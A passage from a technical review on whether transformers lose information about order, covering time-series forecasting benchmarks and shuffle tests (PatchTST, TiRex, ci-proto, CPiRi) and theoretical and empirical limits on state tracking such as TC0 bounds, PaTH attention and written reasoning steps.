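| Embeddings and a linear layer | 0.173 | 0.454 |
| One linear layer | 0.084 | 0.400 |

On exchange rates, replacing Informer's attention increased the error at horizon 96 and closed only 13% to 22% of the gap to the linear model at longer horizons. Removing the other components helped far more at horizon 96, which suggests that attention wasn't the main problem on this dataset. On ETTh1, replacing attention closed 30% to 54% of the gap, depending on the horizon. Attention therefore accounts for a fair share of the gap there, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing order information from the effects of overfitting or Informer's shortcut for computing attention.

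### Patches

Nie and colleagues replied to the challenge with PatchTST, which uses a standard transformer encoder with ordinary self-attention. Its tokens are patches of 16 consecutive time steps. A new patch starts every 8 steps, so an input of 336 steps becomes 42 tokens.

The model turns a patch into a token by multiplying the patch's 16 values by a learned matrix with separate weights for each place in the patch, so reversing the values would change the token even without positional encoding. A learned position vector marks each patch's place in the series. The final linear layer also has separate weights for each patch's place, so it would distinguish the patches' positions even without those vectors.

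PatchTST differs from the earlier transformers in two other ways. It handles each variable as a separate series, which is called channel independence, whereas the earlier models mix all the variables of a time step into one token. It also rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and undoes the rescaling in the forecast.

With inputs of the same length, PatchTST had a lower squared error than DLinear in 30 of 32 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. It also made good use of longer inputs, although Zeng and colleagues had found that most transformers could not. For forecasts 96 steps ahead on the Traffic dataset, its error fell from 0.477 with 96 past steps as input to 0.367 with 336.

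Nie and colleagues then removed the patches and the separate handling of variables in turn. The next table shows the errors at horizon 96.

| Data | DLinear | PatchTST | One time step per token | Patches, variables mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.367 | 0.397 | 0.595 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.196 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.416 |

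The version that separates the variables and uses one time step per token tests the original argument most directly, because each token is a single number with almost no meaning of its own. It beat DLinear in 25 of 32 comparisons across all eight datasets, while the version that used patches but mixed the variables beat DLinear in only 6 of 31. Patches help, but separating the variables matters more, and that has nothing to do with order. The linear models already kept the variables separate, so much of their original advantage may have come from this choice rather than from how they handle time.

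Rescaling also improves PatchTST's accuracy considerably. Nie and colleagues describe its effect as slight, but without it the 336-step PatchTST beat DLinear in only 9 of 32 comparisons. On Traffic at horizon 96, removing it raised PatchTST's error from 0.367 to 0.425, above DLinear's 0.410. DLinear doesn't rescale its input, so NLinear, which subtracts the last input value, is a fairer comparison for the full PatchTST. The full model beat the NLinear results published by Zeng and colleagues in 27 of 32 comparisons, and four of the five exceptions were on ETTh1.

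PatchTST therefore shows that transformers with ordinary self-attention can compete with linear models on these benchmarks. But its tests leave out exchange rates, where the earlier transformers had done worst.

### Shuffle tests on later models

A patched model might forecast well even if its attention layers don't preserve order, because the patches and the final layer could preserve it. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, provide a way to check. One of the models they studied, OneFitsAll, splits a series into patches, passes them through the language model GPT-2 and forecasts with a linear layer. They replaced GPT-2 with a single attention layer, a small transformer block or nothing, and then shuffled the inputs. The error rose by the following percentages:

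| Between patches and final layer | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped | Illness, shuffled | Illness, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 62.1 | 16.6 | 86.2 | 36.7 |
| One attention layer | 68.5 | 15.0 | 108.3 | 44.2 |
| One transformer block | 58.0 | 12.6 | 90.8 | 40.3 |
| Nothing | 58.6 | 19.2 | 68.9 | 17.3 |

If attention destroyed information about order, shuffling should affect models with attention less than the model without it. A full shuffle affected the models with attention about as much as the other model on ETTh1, and more on the illness data.

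A full shuffle also breaks up the patches, which would hurt any of these models. Swapping the halves leaves most patches intact and mainly changes their order, so it is a better test of how the models handle the order of tokens. On ETTh1, the models with attention were slightly less sensitive to the swap than the one without, but on the illness dataset they were at least twice as sensitive. This is hard to reconcile with a general loss of order in the attention layers. Tan and colleagues use the results to address a separate question, arguing that language models have no special ability to represent order in time series.

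*tsGT* (Kuciński, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2024) tested a transformer with no patches and no features designed for time series. The model is built like a small language model, with a causal mask and rotary encoding. It scales each value to between 0 and 1 and writes it as three digit tokens, so 0.123 becomes 1, 2, 3. It then predicts the next digit. To forecast, it generates 1,024 continuations and averages them.

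They trained tsGT on normal series and shuffled the inputs only when making forecasts. This table gives the mean absolute error, relative to the typical size of the series.

| Data | DLinear | tsGT | tsGT, shuffled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.283 |
| Traffic | 0.181 | 0.114 | 0.590 |
| Weather | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.210 |

Shuffling made the errors roughly four to five times as large, so this model depends heavily on order. It also beat DLinear on all three datasets and roughly matched it on a fourth, ETTm2. The evaluation uses a separately trained model for each of 100 overlapping periods, so the result depends less on one lucky test period. But the forecasts extend only 24 steps ahead, while the original challenge concerned horizons of up to 720 steps.

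### Defences of the original claim

Some researchers still think that transformers lose temporal information. Tang and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Patch*, attribute the success of models such as PatchTST to patches rather than attention. They think patches help by smoothing out noise and strengthening local patterns but don't fully fix the loss of temporal information. Their model, PatchMLP, uses patches of several lengths and no attention. It had the lowest error on all eight datasets they tested, ahead of PatchTST and three other transformers.

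This is good evidence that forecasting on these datasets doesn't require attention, but much weaker evidence that attention loses the order, because PatchMLP also differs from PatchTST in its patches, how it separates smooth and noisy components, and how it combines variables. Tang and Zhang also say that attention over single time steps can't beat a one-layer network, but in Nie and colleagues' experiments it usually beat DLinear once the model kept the variables separate.

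Aguilera-Martos and colleagues likewise write that positional encoding seems insufficient for time series. They cite an earlier finding that a standard transformer gives similar forecasts for original and shuffled inputs, though the tsGT results show that this isn't true of transformers in general. Their remedy also keeps self-attention and its softmax, but it lets each time step attend only to a short run of recent steps, like the window layers in hybrid language models. They report that the original transformer with this change outperforms other forecasting transformers.

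*You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) treated insensitivity to order as an advantage. It proposed training transformers on time steps drawn at random from the past instead of on consecutive ones, on the grounds that they could still make reasonable predictions. Bakhshaliyev, Burchert and colleagues (2026) more cautiously shuffle only selected patches to make the training data more varied.

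### What the benchmarks can measure

The standard datasets may also be too simple to show which design handles time better. Zeng and colleagues suspect that long-range forecasting is feasible only for series with a clear trend or cycle, which a linear model can already capture. In one experiment, they replaced the 96 most recent input steps with the 96 steps before those and had the transformers predict the same 720 future steps. FEDformer's error on Electricity rose only from 0.251 to 0.265. They take this as a sign that the transformers extract little from recent history. But they didn't test the linear models this way, and a forecast that depends mostly on a daily cycle would barely change for any model.

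*How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) argues that a fair comparison must tune the input length separately for each model, which the original comparison did not do. It also finds that the variables in the ETT, Electricity, Weather and Traffic datasets depend very little on one another, so simple linear models can match sophisticated ones. The ability to combine variables is of little use on such data, which may explain why PatchTST gained so much by processing each variable separately.

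Aguilera-Martos and colleagues object that the usual datasets are too small to train transformers on long-term patterns, and propose four larger ones. Zeng and colleagues had already tested whether the amount of data limited these models by training FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic data instead of about 17 months. The error fell in seven of eight comparisons, so they concluded that it did not. However, shrinking a small dataset can't show what a transformer would learn from a far larger and more varied collection of series.

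## Forecasting models pretrained on many time series

In the last few years, developers have begun to train forecasting models on very large and varied collections of time series, much as they train language models on text. These models, often called time series foundation models, can make zero-shot forecasts, meaning that they predict a series from its past values without having been trained on the dataset it comes from. They are a better test of whether transformers can handle time than models trained on one small dataset, because a shortage of data is less likely to explain their errors.

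Most comparisons use two benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. GIFT-Eval covers 55 datasets, counting each sampling frequency of a dataset separately. Of these, 34 have one forecast horizon and 21 have three, which makes 97 test cases. For each case, the benchmark divides a model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. The final score is the geometric mean of these ratios, so a score of 0.7 means about 30% less error than the seasonal naive forecast. MASE measures the error of a single best forecast, and CRPS measures the error of a forecast that gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes. fev-bench has 100 tasks and uses similar measures. Some of its tasks include covariates, which are additional variables that may help the forecast, such as holidays.

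### A plain transformer at scale

Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a standard design in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*. Their model splits up to 8,192 past and future time steps into patches of 16 and adds a learned position vector to each patch. It then applies twenty layers of ordinary attention without a causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other. The future patches start out blank, and the model predicts them all at once.

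The model by Wen and colleagues tests more directly than PatchTST whether attention loses temporal information even with positional encodings, as Zeng and colleagues argue. PatchTST's final layer could have supplied the order by itself, whereas Wen and colleagues apply the same output layer to every patch. Their model gets the order of values within a patch from the layer that embeds it, but it gets the order of the patches only from the position vectors.

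To forecast 96 steps, the model fills in six blanks, one for each 16-step patch. The blanks are identical apart from their position vectors. Without those vectors, equivariant layers would give all six the same output, so the forecast would repeat every 16 steps and could not follow a daily cycle in hourly data. If added position vectors could not convey enough about time, this model should forecast badly.

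Permutation invariance does not limit transformers in this setting. Wen and colleagues compared a plain transformer with three of the strongest pretrained forecasters on GIFT-Eval. The table gives the plain transformer's error divided by each other model's, with 95% confidence intervals, so values below 1 mean the plain transformer had the lower error.

| Compared with | MASE ratio | CRPS ratio |
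|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 (0.987 to 1.041) | 0.995 (0.965 to 1.022) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 (0.977 to 1.032) | 0.985 (0.958 to 1.012) |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 (0.982 to 1.062) | 0.995 (0.963 to 1.031) |

Every interval includes 1, so the test cases do not show a clear difference between the models. The intervals account only for the choice of test cases, and a second training run might give a slightly different result. The three competing models are also transformers, so the comparison shows that a plain transformer can match more specialised ones, but not how it compares with models that have order built into their architecture.

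The training data made more difference than the size of the model. With only real series, the model's MASE was 0.790. Adding 10 million synthetic series and 4 million mixtures of real ones, for the same number of training steps, reduced it to 0.712. Increasing the model from 33 million to about 260 million parameters with all of this data reduced MASE only from 0.731 to 0.712. In a version trained on more mixtures, extending the input from 2,048 to 8,192 time steps also lowered MASE, from 0.721 to 0.696, mostly by improving forecasts for series with long cycles.

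Pretrained transformers can still lose detail about time, but this may be due more to patches, which group consecutive time steps into one token, than to attention. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested two versions of the Chronos-Bolt forecaster on a signal that combined a slow wave with a fast one. The version with patches of 16 steps largely missed the fast wave. The version with one step per token captured it much better, although it can relate time steps to each other only through attention. Larger patches had an advantage when the series contained many outliers, because they smoothed the outliers out.

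### Four architectures with the same training

Differences in training data make most comparisons between pretrained forecasters hard to interpret. Wen and colleagues therefore trained four small models on the same data for the same number of steps. Three of them have order built into the way they combine patches. These are their scores on GIFT-Eval.

| Architecture | How it combines patches | Parameters | MASE | CRPS |
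|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention with position vectors | 33 million | 0.731 | 0.509 |
| MLP-Mixer | Separate weights for each place | 30 million | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| Mamba-2 | Recurrence in both directions | 37 million | 0.755 | 0.518 |
| Convolutional network | Filters that slide along the series | 30 million | 0.791 | 0.555 |

The transformer had the lowest error on both measures. MLP-Mixer is the closest of these models to the linear ones that beat the early transformers, since its weights are tied to fixed positions in the input. If attention inevitably lost information that such a model keeps, the transformer should have done worse than MLP-Mixer, all else being equal.

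The margins over MLP-Mixer and Mamba-2 are only 2% to 3%, and each result comes from a single training run. Wen and colleagues developed their recipe mainly on the transformer, and they matched the models by parameter count rather than computation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that attention is the best choice for time series, but much better evidence that it does not perform substantially worse than the other architectures.

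### TiRex and the argument from state tracking

Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) present a more specific challenge in *TiRex*. They built TiRex, a recurrent forecaster, from xLSTM, a modern version of the 1990s recurrent network LSTM. They argue that TiRex retains the ability to track a state, meaning to keep an up-to-date record of a system's condition as it changes, while transformers and state-space models do not. They consider this ability critical for forecasts over long horizons. The previous experiment does not test their claim because Mamba-2 is a state-space model, one of a family of recurrent models with simpler updates.

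TiRex is very accurate for its size. On TIME, a newer benchmark with 98 test cases, it had errors of 0.681 (MASE) and 0.565 (CRPS) with about 35 million parameters. The plain transformer of Wen and colleagues has more than seven times as many parameters, and its errors were less than 2% lower, at 0.669 and 0.556. The two models also had different training data.

If state tracking matters most over long horizons, the differences between architectures should grow with the horizon. *Reverso* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks down results by horizon for the 21 GIFT-Eval datasets that have all three. It doesn't include TiRex, but it includes two other models without attention over time in their main layers, FlowState and Reverso. FlowState is a state-space model. Reverso alternates long convolutions with DeltaNet, a recurrent layer similar to those in Kimi K3, and uses attention only in its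 output stage. The table shows MASE.

| Model | Parameters | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer (Wen and colleagues) | 260 million | 0.616 | 0.722 | 0.745 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (transformer) | 200 million | 0.626 | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| FlowState | 18 million | 0.633 | 0.720 | 0.736 |
| Reverso | 2.6 million | 0.634 | 0.699 | 0.741 |

The transformers do better than FlowState and Reverso over short horizons and slightly worse over medium and long ones. At the longest horizon, the largest gap between a transformer and either of these models is 2%. Auer and colleagues would predict this pattern, but state tracking is a doubtful explanation for it. FlowState has the lowest error at the longest horizon, yet it belongs to the class of models that they think cannot track states. Reverso shrinks a series before forecasting if its cycle is too long for the input, which could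 help any architecture over long horizons.

Part of TiRex's success also comes from a training method that works for transformers. Auer and colleagues hid runs of consecutive patches during training, so that the model had to predict across long gaps. In Wen and colleagues' transformer, hiding runs of eight patches instead of scattered single ones reduced MASE from 0.750 to 0.696, an improvement more than twice the gap between their small transformer and Mamba-2.

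The best evidence for recurrence comes from TiRex's successor. *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026) compares the new model with Chronos-2 using matched training data. TiRex-2 did better on GIFT-Eval. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 had the higher skill score, which measures improvement over the seasonal naive forecast, but it used 2.2 times as many active parameters on average. The comparison is not independent, because TiRex-2's developers, who include several of TiRex's creators, ran it themselves. If order were a serious weakness of transformers, one would expect TiRex-2 to show a clearer advantage than a win on one of the two benchmarks.

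### ci-proto's lead on fev-bench

In November 2026, a recurrent model called ci-proto took first place on fev-bench among pretrained forecasters. It handles time with Mamba-3, a state-space model whose updates are linear. In the simplest case, each step replaces the stored state h by ah + b, where a and b depend on the current input. Two steps in a row give

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

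which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore combine many steps in parallel, before it has worked out the state they start from. TiRex contains nonlinear updates that do not combine in this way, so it has to compute them one after another. The order still matters in the linear case, because exchanging the two steps changes the last term to a₁b₂ + b₁. Mamba-3 also rotates parts of its state by amounts that depend on the input, which improves state tracking over Mamba-2.

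The model comes in five sizes, from 3.5 million to 167 million parameters. The largest has the lowest average error and the highest skill score of all the models compared, both for single forecasts and for ranges of outcomes. It beats transformers including Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3 and Mistral's Timestral, whose largest version has 209 million parameters. Even the smallest ci-proto has a lower average error than TimesFM-3 on ranges of outcomes.

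These results show that the best forecasts don't require attention over time. They don't show that leaving it out caused the lead, because no transformer was trained with the same data and methods. The developers of ci-proto, who also ran the evaluation, gave it a second stage of training on additional datasets. They also adjust its forecasts in many ways, such as converting strongly trending series into step-by-step changes before forecasting and averaging each forecast with one made from the same series turned upside down. Several competitors do the same. But on some tasks ci-proto also forecasts each series together with the seven others with the most similar histories, which the developers list as their own addition. They fitted two constants in the adjustments on fev-bench's validation data.

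### Size and memory

Of these comparisons, only accuracy with equal training bears directly on order, and there the small transformer beat a slightly larger recurrent model. A model that needs more parameters for the same accuracy might still be using some of them to work out relations in time that a recurrent model gets from its structure. Reverso makes this plausible, since it reached a MASE of 0.706 on GIFT-Eval with 2.6 million parameters, slightly better than the plain transformer with a hundred times as many. Given the result with equal training, however, Reverso's efficiency may owe more to its other features, such as feeding in the same series at four time scales.

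A transformer that forecasts a live stream has to compare each new patch with all the stored ones, so the work per patch grows with the length of the history. A recurrent model updates a state of fixed size. Podest and colleagues fed 32 million time steps to TiRex-2, a recurrent model, and found no sign that its forecasts got worse. *TempoPFN* (2025) describes another recurrent forecaster that compresses the entire past into a single state and so needs constant memory. This is an advantage for sensors that report every second, but a transformer's greater use of memory and computation does not mean that it loses the order of what it stores.

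ci-proto's developers also tested its memory on one-minute readings of a household's electricity consumption, with a power outage scheduled during the forecast period. A separate variable marked the outages, and the history contained only one earlier outage. The largest ci-proto predicted the scheduled outage's effect almost exactly, even when the earlier outage was 2,000,000 steps (3.8 years) back. With the full history, a forecast took 8 seconds and 21 gigabytes of memory. Four of the five transformers in the test ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor before reaching two million steps. The fifth, Chronos-2, took 42 seconds.

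To solve this task, a model has to find the one earlier moment when the outage marker was on and use what happened to consumption then. It doesn't matter whether that moment came before or after other events, so the task tests retrieval by content over a very long history. TiRex-2, a recurrent model, did not solve it either. It could process the full history in 6 seconds with 5 gigabytes of memory, but it could recall only outages within the last few thousand steps.

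Training probably explains much of the difference. The developers had fine-tuned ci-proto for this purpose on series of up to 1,048,576 steps, including synthetic ones with rare, marked events. The other models had no such training and had to process inputs far longer than they were built for. They could recall the outage when inputs stayed within their normal limits, which range from 2,048 to 32,768 steps. The fine-tuning also lowered ci-proto's skill score on fev-bench by about 1.2 percentage points.

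### Variables that have no order

Both ci-proto and TiRex-2 use recurrence for time but attention to combine variables. A weather station might record temperature, humidity and pressure, and the order of these columns in the file doesn't matter. Podest and colleagues chose attention for this part of TiRex-2 because the number of variables changes from one series to the next and the variables have "no canonical ordering". Attention without positional encodings suits such data because it accepts any number of inputs and is permutation equivariant.

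TiRex-2 does distinguish the series to be forecast (the targets) from the covariates. Targets can attend to covariates, but not the reverse. This prevents future target values from leaking back through covariates whose future is known in advance, such as a holiday calendar. The attention is therefore permutation-equivariant only within each group.

A transformer can take account of order in time while ignoring the order of variables, without any recurrence. *KITE* (Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for predicting rare events in systems such as water networks. It uses rotary encoding to order each variable's patches in time but treats the variables as an unordered set, so the same model can run on systems with different numbers of sensors.

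A model that relies on the order of variables can fail badly when that order changes. In *CPiRi*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several forecasters on traffic data, then shuffled the sensors in the test data but kept the time steps in order. The table gives total absolute error as a percentage of total traffic on one dataset, PEMS-08.

| Model | Sensors in original order | Sensors shuffled |
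|---|---|---|
| Informer | 13.02% | 118.19% |
| STID | 10.90% | 65.18% |
| Crossformer | 11.43% | 39.85% |
| iTransformer | 10.70% | 10.70% |
| CPiRi | 9.43% | 9.43% |

Shuffling the sensors affects Informer most, although its error hardly changed when Zeng and colleagues shuffled its time steps. Informer merges all the sensors' readings at a time step into one token, using separate weights for each sensor, so shuffling the sensors gives every reading the wrong weights. iTransformer instead turns each sensor's whole history into one token and applies attention across the sensors. Its error is the same for any order of the sensors, as the proof of equivariance implies.

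CPiRi combines the two treatments. A pretrained transformer called Sundial, whose weights stay fixed, first processes each sensor's history separately and in order. A small attention layer then exchanges information between the sensors as an unordered set. The sensors are shuffled at every training step, so the layer cannot come to rely on a sensor's place in the list. Without the attention layer, the error on PEMS-08 was 22.69%. The trained layer also worked on sensors left out of training. When only a quarter of the sensors were used in training, accuracy on the full set fell by about 2%.

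Ignoring a sensor's place in the list could reduce accuracy when the set of sensors never changes, because a model could otherwise learn each sensor's typical pattern. On METR-LA, another traffic dataset, STID and Crossformer had lower errors than CPiRi as long as the sensors stayed in their original order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to holiday information that CPiRi did not receive. When the sensors were shuffled, the errors of STID and Crossformer roughly doubled, to about 18%, compared with 9% for CPiRi.

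## Tracking a state through a series of changes

A model can safely ignore the order of a list of sensors, which has no natural order, but order can decide the answer when the list contains instructions that each change something. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 gives BAC, and then swapping those in places 2 and 3 gives BCA. The same two swaps in reverse order give ACB and then CAB. A model that received only the set of swaps could not determine which result was right.

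The puzzle is an example of state tracking, which is also needed to follow a chess game, run a program line by line or remember who has what in a story. The usual test has five objects, which can be arranged in 120 ways. The model is given a list of moves that each rearrange the objects, and it has to give the final arrangement. Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements of five objects S₅. A common variant of the test uses A₅, which contains only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps.

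An ordinary program solves this easily by storing the current arrangement and updating it once per move. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use one layer per move when there are more moves than layers.

### Why a fixed number of layers may not be enough

Some tasks that look sequential have a parallel shortcut, and the puzzle with three cups is one of them. Every rearrangement of three cups consists of a rotation, which moves all the cups r places around a circle, followed by either nothing or one particular swap. A swap reverses the direction of any rotation that comes after it. If fᵢ is 1 when move i includes the swap and 0 when it does not, the whole series amounts to a rotation by

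r₁ + (−1)^(f₁) r₂ + (−1)^(f₁ + f₂) r₃ + …

places, followed by the swap if the total number of swaps is odd. A model can count the swaps before every move at the same time and then add up the signed rotations. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use essentially this argument to show that three objects need only a fixed number of parallel steps, even though the order of the moves matters.

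Nobody has found such a shortcut for five objects, and complexity theory gives a reason to think none exists. The reason involves circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute with zeros and ones. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length. These circuits may get wider as the input grows, and their gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes only two inputs but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

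Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as its numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. David Barrington had shown in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If such a transformer could do this at every input length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most researchers believe they differ, but no one has proved it.

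Even if the conjecture is true, the result only means that such a transformer must fail at some input length. It doesn't give that length, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a transformer might easily solve the same problem on short inputs.

### The limit applies to models that receive the order

The transformers in this proof have positional encodings, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the models have enough precision to store these encodings and to let later layers refer to any position. *PaTH Attention* (2025), which proposes a more powerful encoding, cites a proof that transformers with rotary encoding are also limited to TC⁰.

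These models receive the order of the moves, so permutation invariance can't be the cause. They fail because they have too few consecutive steps of computation to work out the result. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the parallel design that makes transformers fast to train, and suggest, more speculatively, that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

Many recurrent models support this explanation, because they have order built in and share the limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved it for S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models. At each step, these models replace their stored state h by

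Ah + Bx

where x is the current input. The matrix A is the same at every step in S4, and it is diagonal in Mamba. In both cases, a circuit of fixed depth can multiply together the matrices from any number of steps. The matrices also commute, so A₂A₁ equals A₁A₂, whereas the result of two cup swaps depends on which comes first. The final state still depends on the order of the inputs through the terms Bx, but this is not enough to compose permutations of five objects at every length.

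Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at each step and can track five objects with a single layer. Auer and colleagues claimed this kind of advantage for their forecaster TiRex.

Merrill and colleagues also trained models on A₅ and recorded how many layers each needed for more than 90% accuracy. A nonlinear recurrent network needed only one layer at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the series got longer, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. But all three also needed more layers on a task of the same size that has a fixed-depth circuit. The theory therefore explains only part of their difficulty, and the rest may come from training.

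State-space models can escape the limit if A is a general matrix that depends on the input. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) comes close to this by changing Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3. It widens the range of two parameters so that a step can rotate the stored state. The paper proves that one such layer can track A₅ and that three can track permutations of any fixed number of objects. In language modelling, however, a 1.3-billion-parameter version did only about as well as standard Kimi Delta Attention. Ordinary text may seldom require this ability, or training may not develop it.

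### PaTH attention

PaTH puts a similar update into a transformer's positional encoding. With rotary encoding, the score between a query at position i and a key at position j depends on i − j copies of the same rotation, regardless of which tokens stand between them. PaTH replaces each copy with a matrix computed from the token at that position. The score becomes

kⱼᵀ Hⱼ₊₁ Hⱼ₊₂ … Hᵢ qᵢ, where Hₜ = I − βₜ wₜ wₜᵀ

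Here I is the identity matrix, wₜ is a unit vector, and βₜ is a number between 0 and 2. The model computes wₜ and βₜ from token t and its close neighbours.

When βₜ is close to 2, Hₜ is nearly a reflection, and a reflection can swap two entries of a vector. With w = (1, −1, 0)/√2 it swaps the first two entries, and with w = (0, 1, −1)/√2 it swaps the last two. Let the key (1, 0, 0) represent cup A in place 1. Swapping places 1 and 2 turns it into (0, 1, 0), and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives (0, 0, 1). The query (0, 0, 1), which tests for the cup in place 3, gets a score of 1. If the swaps come in the reverse order, the key becomes (0, 1, 0) and the same query gets a score of 0. With rotary encoding, the two scores would be equal for any fixed key and query, because the distance between the key and query positions is the same in both cases.

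*PaTH Attention* proves that one layer with two heads can solve a problem as hard as any in NC¹. PaTH changes only the positional encoding, but it overcomes the limit by adding computation rather than by supplying missing positional information, which the term "positional encoding" somewhat obscures. Rotary encoding already gives the model each move's place in the series. PaTH's matrices also carry out the moves, so part of the tracking takes place inside the encoding. Multiplying a long series of such matrices is itself thought to be impossible for circuits of fixed depth.

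The method also works in small trained models. In one test, a model reads a series of instructions to write, read or ignore a bit, and must recall the last bit written. When 98% of the instructions were "ignore", far more than in training, a one-layer model with rotary encoding made errors 40.3% of the time, compared with 0.0001% for one with PaTH. A transformer of fixed depth can in principle do this task, so the complexity limit doesn't explain the rotary model's errors. On A₅, PaTH needed fewer layers than rotary encoding to exceed 90% accuracy.

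PaTH also improved language models with 760 million parameters, reducing perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.0 to 18.0. Converting an existing model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to PaTH raised its score on a test of applying theorems from 18.1% to 21.9% but lowered its score on a programming test from 82.3% to 77.4%. The repeated multiplication can also make training unstable at low numerical precision.

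### Deeper models and learned shortcuts

Standard transformers can track five objects over long series of moves if they have enough layers. A model can group the moves in any way as long as it keeps their order, because (ab)(cd) gives the same result as applying a, b, c and d in turn. It can therefore combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand moves.

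Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can use this method for any system with a finite number of states. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a construction for n moves that needs

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves and 80 layers for 262,144. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000, apparently because they did not round up.) The impossibility result therefore puts little restriction on a deep model in practice, provided that training finds suitable weights.

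To test this, they trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on A₅ and measured the longest series that the best model of each depth could track with at least 95% accuracy. Tracking n moves required about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers, so 6 layers could handle about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length took about five more layers. Extra width helped much less; doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven moves.

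Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 different systems, including permutations of five objects, using series of 100 steps. On every system, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy. When they tested simpler tasks on longer series than those in training, accuracy fell sharply. One of these tasks was to decide whether a string contains an even number of 1s, which doesn't depend on order. They suspect the model had learned to count the 1s and memorised which totals were even, so it failed on totals it had rarely or never seen.

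Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models such as Pythia-160M to track permutations of three or five objects over series of 100 moves. They then replaced the model's internal activity for part of the series and checked whether the answer changed. The results fit the pairwise method, with each layer combining longer stretches of moves. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even and then used a similar method for the rest. None of the models appeared to go through the moves one at a time. The models were accurate on series up to roughly the training length and much less accurate on longer ones.

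Language models also seem not to track changes step by step in ordinary prose. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which objects are put somewhere, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a record as they processed the text. The models handled removals by attaching a general "removed" tag to an object, which led to predictable errors.

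A newer approach is to reuse layers and add recurrence. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy after 256 swaps of five objects, while a standard transformer got 0.85%, about chance for 120 possible arrangements. *PAR* (2026), which uses the same test, states that the training series had at most 32 moves. At 512 swaps, the new model's accuracy was 55.7% and varied widely between training runs. When each move could be any of the 120 rearrangements rather than a single swap, its accuracy stayed close to chance. The two versions of the task are equally hard in complexity theory, so the difference must come from what the model managed to learn.

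### Writing out the steps

A model can also write down the arrangement after each move. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the arrangement already written. The TC⁰ limit does not cover models that read their own output. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a model that writes down each arrangement needs only one or two layers to compose permutations of any fixed number of objects. It does have to write enough steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model is still within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A number proportional to the length is sufficient.

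*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested how well Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, tracks items through a series of rearrangements. Without written reasoning, the model tracked five items correctly through two rearrangements in only 3 of 100 cases. When it failed, it had usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. With written steps, it succeeded in 96 of 100 cases and made no mistakes on any series of 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements. It was less reliable on longer series, getting every step right in 23 of 25 series of 64, 6 of 8 series of 128 and 1 of 4 series of 256.

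The complexity limit can't explain the failures with two rearrangements. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so a model could in principle memorise the result of each one.

Lee also gave ten other models documents in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. The models could reason in writing but not run code. In a second test, they only had to list who swapped in each line, and an ordinary program combined the swaps. The table shows how many documents each model got completely right, out of five with 1,000 swaps.

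| Model | Reasoning alone | Listing swaps for a program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | 5 |
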